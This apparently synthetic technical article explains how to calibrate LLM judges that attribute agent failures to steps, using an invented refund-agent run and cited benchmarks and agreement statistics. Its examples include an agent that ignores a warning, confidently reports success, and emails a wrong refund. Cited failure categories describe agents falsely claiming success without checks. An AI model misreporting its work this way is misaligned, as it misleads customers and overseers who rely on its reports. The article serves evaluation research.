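# Calibrating LLM judges that diagnose why an agent failed

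## What a diagnostic judge does, and how it differs from a grader

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. It uses software tools to search documents, query databases or edit files, and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. The harness is the program that feeds the model its inputs and runs its tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" to mean the model and the harness together. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, actions, tool results and written reasoning, numbered by step.

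Agents produce many long trajectories, so developers have other language models read them. An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates another system's output. Most LLM judges work as graders, which decide whether a run succeeded. A diagnostic judge takes a failed run and states what caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution, which means naming the step, and often the agent or component, responsible for the failure. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that the attribution determines which component engineers repair and sometimes whom an organisation holds accountable.

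### Verdict and diagnosis

The answer a grader needs is often outside the transcript. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer their flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For coding agents, a test suite provides the answer. In cases like these, a few lines of ordinary code can do the grading, and a team that uses an LLM grader anyway can check its verdicts against the actual outcome.

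A diagnosis contains more than a grade. It names a step, gives a mechanism (what went wrong there and how the damage spread), and implies a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Blaming a failure on step 3 implies that a better step 3 would have improved the run's chances. The transcript has no record of that other run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. The verdict doesn't help much either, because a final pass or fail does not identify the faulty step, as Xu and Gao (2026) observe in *Auditing Failure Attribution*.

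Some diagnoses are still fairly easy. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents had to count the films shared by two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, another compared the rankings and left out a film that the table placed tenth, so the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. A grader needs to check only that final number. A diagnostic judge has to trace the error back to step 16, but that diagnosis is hard to dispute because the information was correct before that step and the wrong count followed directly from it.

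### A failed refund

In an invented run with more than one mistake, an agent at an online shop must refund a customer for late deliveries. Under the current policy, the shop refunds 20% of the value of each late order. The rate is 10% in an older version of the policy, which is still in the document store. The customer has three late orders: two on the first page of the order list, worth $80 and $120, and one on the second page, worth $100. The shop owes 20% of $300, which is $60.

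| Step | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent reads the customer's ticket |
| 2 | It searches for the refund policy and finds two versions |
| 3 | It opens the outdated version, which has no notice saying that a newer one exists |
| 4 | It looks up the customer's account |
| 5 | It opens the order list and reads page 1 of 2 |
| 6 | It confirms that two orders on that page arrived late |
| 7 | It calculates 10% of $200 |
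| 8 | It issues a refund of $20; the shop allows one refund per ticket, and it is final |
| 9 | It opens the ticket to close it, and a warning appears: three late deliveries on file, two covered |
| 10 | It reasons that the third is probably a duplicate entry, and carries on |
| 11 | It emails the customer to confirm the $20 |
| 12 | It reports that the task succeeded |

The grader needs only one comparison to fail the run, since $20 is not $60. Diagnosing the failure is harder because at least four explanations are defensible.

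Step 3 is the first mistake, and it halved the rate for everything that followed. A second reader could excuse it because the old policy looked valid, and instead blame step 5, where the agent had "page 1 of 2" in front of it and read no further. A third could blame step 8, because every error was repairable until then. A $60 refund at that step would have passed the check by itself, although nothing the agent had read would have led it to that amount. By step 10 the refund was final, so no correction could have passed the grader's check, but the agent could still have passed the ticket to a member of staff instead of confidently telling the customer that all was well. Step 10 is therefore the one to fix for a team worried mainly about failures that nobody notices.

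The arithmetic is a problem for the first two diagnoses. Correcting only step 3 and leaving the rest of the run unchanged makes the agent refund 20% of $200, or $40. Correcting only step 5 makes it refund 10% of $300, or $30. Both runs still fail, because the correct refund is $60 and the agent reaches it only by getting both steps right. Yet many benchmarks require the judge to name a single step.

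These traps are ordinary. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated retailer whose late-delivery tasks include an outdated policy, lists that show five entries at a time, and refunds that the agent cannot reverse. Its checker compares refunds to the cent. The 62 failed runs that Canale and Soulis selected for diagnosis average 66 steps, so the refund run is comparatively short.

### Two meanings of calibration

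People who say that they have "calibrated" a judge can mean either of two things.

Agreement calibration means adjusting a judge, usually through its instructions or examples, until its diagnoses match reference labels, which are the causes recorded for a set of trajectories. Anthropic uses the word this way when it advises developers to calibrate LLM graders closely against human experts. The raw agreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. In Jarmak's extreme example, two graders pass every submission, so they agree on every item even though neither has shown that it can recognise a defect.

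A judge's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the judge is right, so about 70% of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) treat measuring calibration as a separate problem from measuring agreement with humans, the focus of most research on LLM judges. They also stress that calibration holds only for a particular mix of cases. A judge whose probabilities are sound on refund tickets may be badly off on coding tasks.

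A judge can be well calibrated without agreeing with the labels, and vice versa. Suppose one judge names the labelled step in 40% of runs and always states 40% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but most of its diagnoses are wrong. Another judge names the labelled step in 80% of runs and always states 99% confidence. It agrees well with the labels, but a team that skips human review whenever confidence exceeds 95% would miss all its mistakes. The second pattern is the familiar one. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of LLM judges significantly overstates how often they are correct.

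A diagnostic judge's answer normally counts as correct if it matches the reference label, so errors in the labels affect both kinds of calibration. If the label on the refund run is step 3, a judge that answers step 8 with 70% confidence counts as wrong on both measures, even if it has good reasons for choosing step 8.

### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that established failure attribution as a task for language models. It is built from 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles take turns on one problem. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems to suit particular questions. The other, Magentic-One, is a general-purpose system designed by hand. It supplied 58 of the logs, some up to 130 steps long.

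Three experts labelled each log with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason in plain language. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if the run would succeed once the mistaken action was replaced with a correct one, with everything before it unchanged and the later actions adjusted to be correct too. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Under this definition, step 3 is the decisive error in the refund run, because adjusting the later actions also fixes steps 5 and 8. The experts applied the definition by reading the logs, without rerunning anything, and followed guidelines to "allow for some subjectivity".

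The benchmark came with three ways of prompting a judge:

- All at once: the judge receives the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge sees the log grow by one step at a time and says whether the newest step contains an error. The first "yes" ends the search. On the refund run, a judge that recognised the outdated policy would stop at step 3 and never see the unread page.
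- Binary search: the judge says which half of the log contains the critical mistake, then receives only that half, and so on down to one step. Twelve steps take three or four rounds.

With GPT-4o as the judge, averaged over both kinds of system and over runs with and without the right answer to the original question in the prompt, the results were:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
| --- | --- | --- |
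| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, which is barely above chance. No single method achieved both. Showing the judge the whole log at once helped it identify the agent but reduced its step accuracy to below chance. On the longest logs, from 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero with every method. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o.

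Newer models have changed this less than one might expect. Deng and colleagues reran the three methods with three 2026 models. The all-at-once method still found the exact step in only 14.7% to 17.9% of logs, while binary search reached 37.5% with the best model. Their own method, which first maps how later steps use the results of earlier ones, reached 52.7% for the step and 72.3% for the agent. Later work disputes what such scores measure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on its data. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low scores on Who&When to the benchmark's assumption that each failure has one true cause.

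### Why diagnoses are harder to calibrate than verdicts

A grader chooses between two answers, so a random guess is right half the time. A diagnostic judge has to identify both the step that caused the failure and the mechanism. A random guess at the step alone is right one time in twelve on the refund run, and about 1.5% of the time on a run of 66 steps. A grader can also express its confidence that a run passed as one number, whereas a diagnostic judge has to divide its confidence among all the steps that might be to blame.

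Several of those steps may be valid answers. Anthropic recommends rewriting a pass/fail task if two experts don't independently reach the same verdict on it. A diagnostic judge works on failures that have already happened, which can't be rewritten to make experts agree. In and colleagues report that their expert annotators disagreed about the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases. Scoring against one label then penalises good answers. Canale and Soulis criticise earlier benchmarks for counting a different but equally valid point of repair as an error.

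Labels are also scarce, because each one takes an expert's time. The three annotators of Who&When spent about 84 hours on 184 logs, about 27 minutes per log, and In and colleagues' benchmark has 289 logs. Automated pipelines have produced thousands of labels, but these are less certain to be correct. A couple of hundred labels may be enough to reveal a poor judge in agreement calibration, but confidence calibration needs more. Sorting 184 diagnoses into ten equal groups by stated confidence puts only about 18 in each group. If the true success rate in one group is 70%, the observed rate will often fall anywhere between 60% and 80% by chance.

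Spending more on experts would not provide the independent check that the grader gets from the database. The nearest equivalent is counterfactual replay, which restores a run to an earlier state, changes one action and lets the agent continue. Replay requires an environment that can be restored, which rules out a live shop that has already paid out a refund. Most diagnoses are therefore checked against another reading of the same transcript, and two readers can make the same mistake.

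The last difficulty is that a wrong diagnosis can be as convincing as a right one. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges decided whether to accept or reject candidate answers. When a wrong answer came with a plain, plausible explanation, their rejection rate fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Those judges assessed answers, not diagnoses, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a diagnosis nearly always comes with an explanation, and a trajectory also contains the agent's own explanations. In the refund run, the agent dismisses the third late delivery at step 10 as a duplicate entry. A judge that accepts this explanation has no reason to look for a second page of orders, and can produce a fluent account of the failure that blames only the outdated policy.

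## Deciding what counts as the cause

Two experts can agree on everything that happened in the refund run and still label it differently, one choosing step 3 and the other step 8, if nobody has told them what "the cause" means. Whoever writes the labelling instructions has to define it before collecting any labels. The judge's prompt needs the same definition, or the judge may score low only because it and the annotators used different ones.

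### What goes into a label

A step number by itself gives an engineer little to work with and a second annotator nothing to check. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-MFA*, use a four-part label for 270 failed runs by agents that operate computer screens or simulated robots. Each label contains:

- the location of the source error, as a range of steps
- its type, which combines a stage (such as observation or reasoning) with a mechanism (such as misinterpretation)
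- the evidence, with pointers to particular screenshots, messages or tool results
- the path from the source error to the final failure

In one of these runs, the agent misread a grade B on a worksheet as an A at step 26. It therefore applied a full allowance instead of 80% at step 75, and entered an inflated amount at step 83. Anyone can check this diagnosis by looking at the grade on the worksheet.

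A team that wants to repair something also needs to know the responsible component and the correction. For the two early errors in the refund run, the entries could be:

| Field | Wrong rate | Missing order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step | 3 | 5 |
| Component | Agent, and the document store, which has no notice on the old policy | Agent |
| Mechanism | Relied on an outdated document | Stopped before the end of a list |
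| Evidence | Two versions in the search results at step 2; 10% in the calculation at step 7 | "Page 1 of 2" at step 5; the warning at step 9 |
| Correction | Compare the versions and use the current one | Open page 2 |

The correction makes a label testable, because someone can replay the run with that change. A correction may use only what the agent knew or could have done at that step. This rules out "Refund $60" as a correction for step 8 but allows "Stop, and reread the policy and the order list."

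The component field exists because the agent is not always at fault. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, assembled a set of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks and rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one case, the simulated environment never produced the event that grading depended on, and one agent spent 36 hours and 270 steps receiving empty notifications. In other cases, the grader's reference answer was wrong, and all 16 combinations of model and harness had reached the same correct answer. Blaming one of the agent's steps in such a run would lead engineers to fix an agent that had done nothing wrong. The LLM that audited these tasks could therefore attribute failures to task design, agent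 weakness, infrastructure or a mixture.

### Four definitions of the causal step

Once the annotator has decided that the agent is at fault, they have to choose which step caused the failure. Four definitions of the cause are in use, and they lead to different answers for the refund run.

| Definition | Steps in the refund run |
| --- | --- |
| The earliest error | 3 |
| The earliest error the agent never recovered from | 3 |
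| The action that made the goal unreachable | 8 |
| Any step whose correction changes the outcome | None, one or several, depending on what happens to the later steps |

The earliest error is the easiest to find, but it can be harmless. If the agent had opened the wrong customer's account and corrected itself a step later, that error would not explain why the refund was wrong. Zhao and colleagues so exclude errors that the agent later corrects and that don't affect the outcome. Under this rule, the refund run keeps its label at step 3 only because the agent never went back to the current policy. If it had done so before the calculation, the label would move to step 5.

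If the cause is defined as the action that made the goal unreachable, it is step 8, where the refund became final. This definition helps a team decide where to put a safeguard, such as a second check before any payment. It is less helpful for finding the original mistake, since step 8 correctly carried out a bad calculation. It also works poorly when every step before the last can be undone. An agent editing a file can still repair it until it submits, so the last step tends to get the label whatever went wrong.

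The remaining definition, though it sounds the most rigorous, is incomplete until the instructions specify what happens after the correction. If the later decisions stay as they were, neither step 3 nor step 5 qualifies, because the run needed both corrections. If an expert may also correct everything afterwards, as in Who&When, steps 3, 5, 7 and 8 all qualify, and step 3 is the cause only because the rule is to choose the earliest. If the agent continues from the corrected step, the result can vary between attempts, because even with the right policy the agent may or may not read the second page.

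In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), annotators follow a more practical rule. They look for the earliest point in the run that the trace supports as a source of the failure and at which someone could intervene. After practising on labelled examples, all three annotators chose exactly the same point in 74% of runs.

None of these definitions selects step 10 when the outcome is the refund amount, but step 10 is the obvious answer when the outcome is whether the shop finds out about its mistake. The instructions therefore have to name the failure the annotator is explaining. For the refund agent, "the customer received the wrong amount" is specific enough, while "the task failed" is not.

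### When two errors each suffice

The usual test for a cause is whether the failure would have happened without it. This test doesn't work for the refund run. Correcting only the outdated policy or only the unread page would still have left the refund wrong because of the other error. Taken literally, the test therefore counts neither error as a cause.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one event would have been enough to cause it. In the standard example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition of actual causation, an event can be a cause if the outcome depends on it in a suitable variant of the situation, such as one where the other arsonist stays at home. The full definition limits which variants are suitable, since otherwise almost anything would count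 as a cause.

If the agent in the refund run had read both pages of orders, it would have refunded $30 under the old policy and $60 under the current one, so step 3 makes the difference. If it had used the current policy, it would have refunded $40 after reading one page and $60 after reading both, so step 5 also makes the difference. Both steps are therefore causes. Under Halpern's 2015 revision, which lets one hold other facts fixed only as they actually were, the cause is steps 3 and 5 together, and each step is part of it.

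Annotators can apply this without the formalism. If correcting one error would not have saved the run, they should find the smallest group of errors that would have saved it if corrected together, and label that group. They should also note whether the run needed all of the corrections or any one of them. A list such as "3, 5" doesn't show which, and the difference affects how the judge is scored. A judge that names only step 3 has found half of the cause if both corrections were needed, but a complete repair if either was enough.

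Forcing a single label can also leave an error unfixed. If only the earliest error counts, the label omits step 5. A shop that acted on the label would withdraw the old policy, but the next customer with a late order on page 2 would still receive too little.

### Errors of omission

The unread page raises a second problem, because an omission has no step number. The agent was right to read page 1 at step 5. Its mistake was doing other things at steps 6, 7 and 8 while page 2 remained unread. One workable convention is to label the step where the need for the missing action became visible, here step 5. Another is to label the whole period in which the action would still have helped. Zhao and colleagues' labels allow this because they give the source error as a range.

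The instructions must also limit which omissions count. The agent never telephoned the courier either, but nobody would call that the cause. A reasonable limit is to count an omission only if the task, a rule or something on the screen called for the action and the agent could have taken it. Shi and colleagues include a similar limit in a category called "Unverified Claim", which applies when an agent declares a task complete without a substantive check, even though one was available, and no more specific cause explains the failure.

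People can apply that definition consistently. Two panels of annotators reached a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An LLM judge working from a definition of the same category did far worse, with a kappa of 0.08 against the reference labels. It reported one case, while the labels had 21. The judge reached 0.66 on "Silent Deliverable", where the agent never produces a required file, although there were only six such cases. A missing file usually triggers an error message that the judge can cite, whereas a check that never happened leaves no trace. The definition's wording may also have contributed to the low score, because it requires the reader to rule out eight other explanations first.

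### Building the list of causes

Annotators need a fixed list of mechanisms, because causes described in their own words can't be counted. The list can come from theory. Zhao and colleagues define six stages that information passes through in an agent (observation, representation, internal state, reasoning, action and verification) and nine mechanisms. Such a list can include causes that have not yet appeared in the data, but its categories may overlap in practice. The outdated policy could be labelled "stale state", because the information was no longer current, or "selection decision error", because the agent chose the wrong document. Zhao and colleagues supply questions for separating some of the categories, such as whether the agent misread a value or read it correctly but assigned it to the wrong thing.

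The alternative is to read failed runs and group what goes wrong. The best-known early list is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It has 14 failure modes in three groups, which *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) summarises as faults in specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verifying or ending the task. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to agents that automate IT operations.

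A list of failure modes built from traces reflects the systems that produced those traces. MAST came from agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different parties and keep private information. Two of its five failure modes for finding and delegating to other agents have no counterpart in MAST. Conversely, a shop with one refund agent doesn't need categories for agents misunderstanding each other.

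Shi and colleagues had a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.7 read each failed run in a sample and describe the root cause in one sentence. They clustered these descriptions and merged near-duplicates into 16 candidate causes, though the annotators eventually used a list of 18. Two panels of three people then labelled 182 other failed runs, deciding whether each cause applied and citing evidence. (The paper's main text gives 200 runs and two annotators.) The panels' pooled kappa was 0.66, and 12 of the 18 causes reached the 0.5 threshold the researchers had set for trusting a category.

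The definitions from that project are a good model for labelling instructions. Each has a short description, a decision procedure and a list of exclusions that point to the neighbouring category. To label a run "Algorithmic Bug", an annotator must quote the faulty line or a test result that pinpoints the error. Reasoning that there must be a bug because the run failed is not enough. A definition for the refund agent in the same style could read:

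> **Outdated source.** The agent relied on a document that a newer version had replaced. Match if the agent could reach the newer version and a rule or figure from the old one affected the result. Quote both versions. Do not match if the agent could not reach the newer version (document store fault) or if it read the current version and misapplied it (policy misapplied).

Annotators also need to know how many causes they may choose. Allowing one label per run makes the totals add up to 100%, but doesn't show which causes occur together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allowed several labels on each of 3,211 failed runs, and found that failures to recover often occurred with other kinds of failure. It concluded that isolated first errors mattered less than failures of repair, verification and agreement, which labeling only the first error could not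 have shown.

A common compromise is to record every cause that applies and mark one as primary, as the annotators in *Repair or Resample?* did. This requires a rule for choosing the primary cause. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a rule to decide which phase of the work had failed when agents tested computer systems for security holes. They labelled the main obstacle rather than its consequences. For example, if an agent picks the wrong part of a website to attack and every later attack on it fails, they label the choice of target as the failure.

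Finally, the list needs an "undetermined" option, or annotators will guess and their guesses will look like any other label. Even *DoVer* (2025), which tests explanations of a failure by intervening in the run, confirmed or refuted only 30–60% of them. The option works best when annotators can choose it for each field separately. In the refund run, it is clear at which step the agent left the second page unread, but the record does not show whether the agent overlooked "page 1 of 2" or saw it and decided not to open the next page. "Undetermined" should also be separate from "other", which is for known causes that are not on the list.

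### How fine the categories should be

Annotators have fewer ways to disagree when the categories are fewer and broader. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang ask whether a coding agent's failure reflects the agent's limitations or a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous specification or a broken environment. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.929 on a software engineering benchmark. Their system, AutoTriage, uses a judge that can run code and tests in a sandbox, and the best of nine configurations reached 0.833. Weaker judges blamed the task too often, building plausible defences of the agent.

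Broad categories do not guarantee agreement, however. Shi and colleagues' annotators faced a similar question: whether a grader had enforced a requirement missing from the instructions. One panel found 16 such cases and the other 34, for a kappa of only 0.32. Their runs came from many different benchmarks, and this was one of 18 causes to consider, so the two results are not directly comparable. But a team should not assume that its annotators will reach 0.929 just because they have only two categories to choose from. In Yu and colleagues' calibration sample of 60 runs, kappa was about the same for the phase that failed (0.73) as for nine more specific causes (0.71 on average). Individual causes ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, so the clarity of a category seems to have mattered more than its breadth.

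A broad label may be too vague to show what needs fixing. "Agent failure" is a fair label for the refund run, but it covers both the old policy and the unread page. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* measured a version of this problem by asking models to find known defects in benchmark tasks. Models often flagged a defective task for the wrong reason, so counting every flagged defective task as a success overstated their real success rate by up to 54 percentage points.

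Shi and colleagues calibrated a judge built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave it the task, the grader's code and output, the full trajectory and 12 definitions of possible causes, and asked for up to three causes with a citation for each. Over 14 rounds they adjusted the definitions to bring its answers closer to the reference labels. Asking for a shortlist worked better than asking a separate yes-or-no question about each cause, and short definitions sometimes worked better than elaborate ones. For runs that had timed out, a long instruction to prioritize timeout as the cause reduced kappa from 0.48 to zero. The final judge reached a pooled kappa of 0.51. It would probably do somewhat worse on new runs, because Shi and colleagues tuned and scored it on the same 182 runs.

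| Cause | Meaning | Kappa between panels | Judge's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong Factual Answer | A short answer is wrong | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Hidden-Test Regression | The supplied tests passed, the hidden ones failed | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Environment Block | Missing data, tools or network access stopped the agent | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| False Success Claim | The agent's own check passed, but the result was wrong | 0.74 | 0.44 |
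| Algorithmic Bug | A sound approach contained a specific defect | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Wrong Output Schema | The content was partly right but in the wrong format | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The judge did best on "Wrong Factual Answer", which is hardly a cause because it only repeats the grader's verdict, much as "wrong refund amount" would for the refund run. "Algorithmic Bug" would be more useful to an engineer, but the judge was much less reliable on it. The judge was not reliable on every error visible in the output, though, since it often missed formatting errors. When Shi and colleagues applied the judge to about 6,000 runs, "Wrong Factual Answer" was the most common result for every combination of model and harness, at 23–27%. They also reported "Algorithmic Bug" separately, at 15–23%, but those figures deserve more caution because the label's kappa was low.

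Adding detail to a label does not always make it more useful either. Zhao and colleagues had five models take over failed runs just before the source error, and gave them a correct diagnosis. With the error's location and type, the models succeeded in 30.9% of attempts on average. Adding the evidence and the path to failure raised this only to 31.9%. The gain came from runs that nobody could diagnose without looking at images, where the evidence alone added 2.6 points. The path added nothing once the models had the evidence. An engineer might use the same information differently than a model resuming a failed run, but the result suggests that annotators' time is better spent citing evidence than reconstructing the full path to failure.

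A team can keep both levels by collecting specific causes and grouping them afterwards, as Yu and colleagues do with nine causes in four groups. When annotators keep confusing two specific causes, the team should merge them only if both lead to the same fix. The shop should keep "outdated source" and "unread page" apart, because it fixes the first by archiving a document and the second by changing a tool so that it returns every order. Annotators would probably agree more often if both were labeled "incomplete information", but the shop should improve the definitions instead.

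## Collecting expert labels and measuring disagreement

Once a team has settled on a definition and a list of causes, experts can start labelling. The team should record how often the experts agree before they discuss anything, because a judge's score is hard to interpret without that figure. If two experts name the same step in only 40% of runs, a judge that matches one of them 40% of the time may be doing as well as the other expert.

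### From failed runs to first labels

The labelled runs should be a random sample of the failures the judge will diagnose in use. Researchers often leave out runs that failed for reasons outside the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded runs whose only problem was an API timeout, because the responsible step is easy to find. That is reasonable for comparing attribution methods, but a judge that will be used on runs with timeouts needs some in its test set. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the judge blames the agent for them.

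Mixing in a few successful runs also helps show whether annotators report mistakes in every run they read. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a human annotator reported a mistake in only 1 of 10 successful runs, but found none in 7 of 30 failed runs.

In and colleagues screened their annotators through the freelance platform Upwork. Applicants first had to explain in an interview what failure attribution is and how they would read a log. They then labelled several test logs, which the researchers checked for correctness, consistency and clear reasoning. The three who passed had from five to more than ten years of experience with AI systems.

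Each expert should then work alone. Annotators for In and colleagues wrote a reason and an ideal action, meaning what the agent should have done instead, for each step they flagged. Comparing the ideal actions reveals disagreements that step numbers alone would miss. Two people can both choose step 8 of the refund run, one because the agent should have reread the policy and the other because every payment needs a second check, and these diagnoses call for different repairs.

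Reading long logs is slow, so many teams let a language model help. This can inflate agreement, because annotators who follow the model's suggestions will also agree with each other. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding agents' runs and two people reviewed each failed run. Their kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, but both had started from the same draft. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a model proposed likely error regions and each run went to a single annotator, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a model more cautiously. It summarised what the agents had done to help annotators navigate the logs, but didn't suggest a cause.

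### How often three experts flagged the same step

MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, had three experts label every log without steering them toward a single answer. Of its 289 logs, 169 come from Magentic-One and average 33 steps, while 120 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and average 8. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a Magentic-One log and about 14 on a shorter one, for a total of about 346 expert-hours. At 14 minutes per log, three annotators would need a combined 70 hours to label 100 runs like the refund run.

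Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. In and colleagues conclude that the cause of a failure depends on the observer's idea of a correct run. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts a plan that starts with writing code, so they blame different steps.

Some of the disagreement may arise simply because the written instructions asked annotators to mark each action as correct or incorrect, including every repeat of the same failure, and many incorrect actions do no lasting harm. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked errors in 50 failed runs. All three agreed on 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others.

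Suppose three annotators label the refund run. One flags only the first mistake, step 3. Another flags both original mistakes, steps 3 and 5. The third flags every incorrect action, steps 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. They may agree completely about what happened, yet only one of the five flagged steps (20%) has three flags, one (20%) has two, and three (60%) have one, which is close to the split in MP-Bench.

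Different thresholds probably don't explain all of the disagreement, though. If the experts had differed only in strictness, with one always the strictest and another always the most lenient, those two would have disagreed on about 84% of the flagged steps. But disagreement between annotators reached only about 60%, according to In and colleagues. So the more lenient experts must also have flagged some steps that a generally stricter colleague didn't, either because the colleague missed them or because the two saw the failure differently.

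LongRCA Bench removes the threshold by asking for one step, the earliest that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. Its annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students, and its runs average 156 steps. In 310 pairs of labels for the same run, the annotators agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. The two steps were more than 20 apart in 38.1% of pairs and between 6 and 20 apart in only about 12%, so most disagreements seem to have been about different events rather than about where one event began. Given the length of the runs, some students may have missed errors.

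People agree far more on whether a run failed than on why it failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of the runs they both judged.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but annotators agree more often by luck when there are few options or when one option is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often two annotators would agree by chance if each kept using the labels at their usual rates:

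kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read 100 failed refund runs and decide whether each of two causes applies.

| Cause | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated source | 41 | 18 | 41 | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Wrong account | 5 | 18 | 77 | 82% | 76% | 0.25 |

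For "outdated source", each annotator says yes in 50 runs. By chance, they would both say yes in 25% of runs and both say no in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. For "wrong account", each says yes in only 14 runs. Chance agreement is higher, at 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.76, so kappa is lower, at 0.25.

Both rows show the counts to expect if each annotator independently judges 90% of runs correctly, when the first cause is present in 50 runs and the second in 5. Kappa is lower for "wrong account" only because that cause is rare. The low value is still a useful warning, since the annotators agree on just 5 of the 23 runs where either said yes, but it doesn't show that the definition is bad. A team should report the counts next to each kappa, and find more examples of a rare cause before rewriting its definition.

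The same effect appears in real data. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs and 97.7% of another's, but kappa was slightly lower for the first agent (0.86 versus 0.88).

Correcting for chance matters less for step numbers than for categories, because two people choosing among dozens of steps rarely pick the same one by chance. Qi and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among three or more annotators. On coding runs, pairs of annotators chose the same critical step 66.7% of the time, and kappa was 0.67. On customer-service runs, they agreed 68.9% of the time on what kind of information the error contradicted, but kappa was only 0.41 because having few categories made chance agreement more likely.

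When annotators may choose several causes, a team can calculate kappa for each cause separately, as Yu and colleagues did. They also reported an average Jaccard similarity of 0.80. This measure divides the number of causes that both annotators chose by the number that at least one chose. If one annotator labels the refund run with steps 3 and 5 and another with only step 3, the similarity is 0.5.

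Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped some runs, and lets the team decide how much each disagreement counts. For causes, any two different labels usually count as a full disagreement. For steps, distance should matter, because annotators who choose steps 40 and 41 have probably noticed the same mistake, while those who choose steps 40 and 70 probably haven't. Squaring the distance is standard for numbers, but it would count a 30-step disagreement 900 times as much as a one-step disagreement, and a few long runs would dominate the result. Capping the penalty at, say, ten steps avoids this.

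A simpler approach is to count two labels as agreeing if they fall within a fixed number of steps of each other. In LongRCA Bench, 50.3% of pairs were within five steps. Five steps is a narrow window in a run of 156, but on the refund run a window of five around step 5 would accept everything from step 1 to step 10. In *SearchAuditor*, the annotator marks a tolerance span around the critical step in each run, so the window can vary. Even then, distance is only a rough guide to whether two people mean the same error. Steps 3 and 5 of the refund run are close together, but one concerns the policy and the other the order list.

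### Discussion and adjudication

After measuring agreement, the team has to resolve the disagreements. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-round procedure. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and the three annotators had each spent at least a year building and debugging such systems.

1. Each annotator read complete runs alone, named the responsible component and the decisive step, and marked each label as confident or uncertain.
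2. The three discussed every run that anyone had marked uncertain until they all agreed.
3. Each annotator checked some of the others' labels, and the group reopened any that looked inconsistent.

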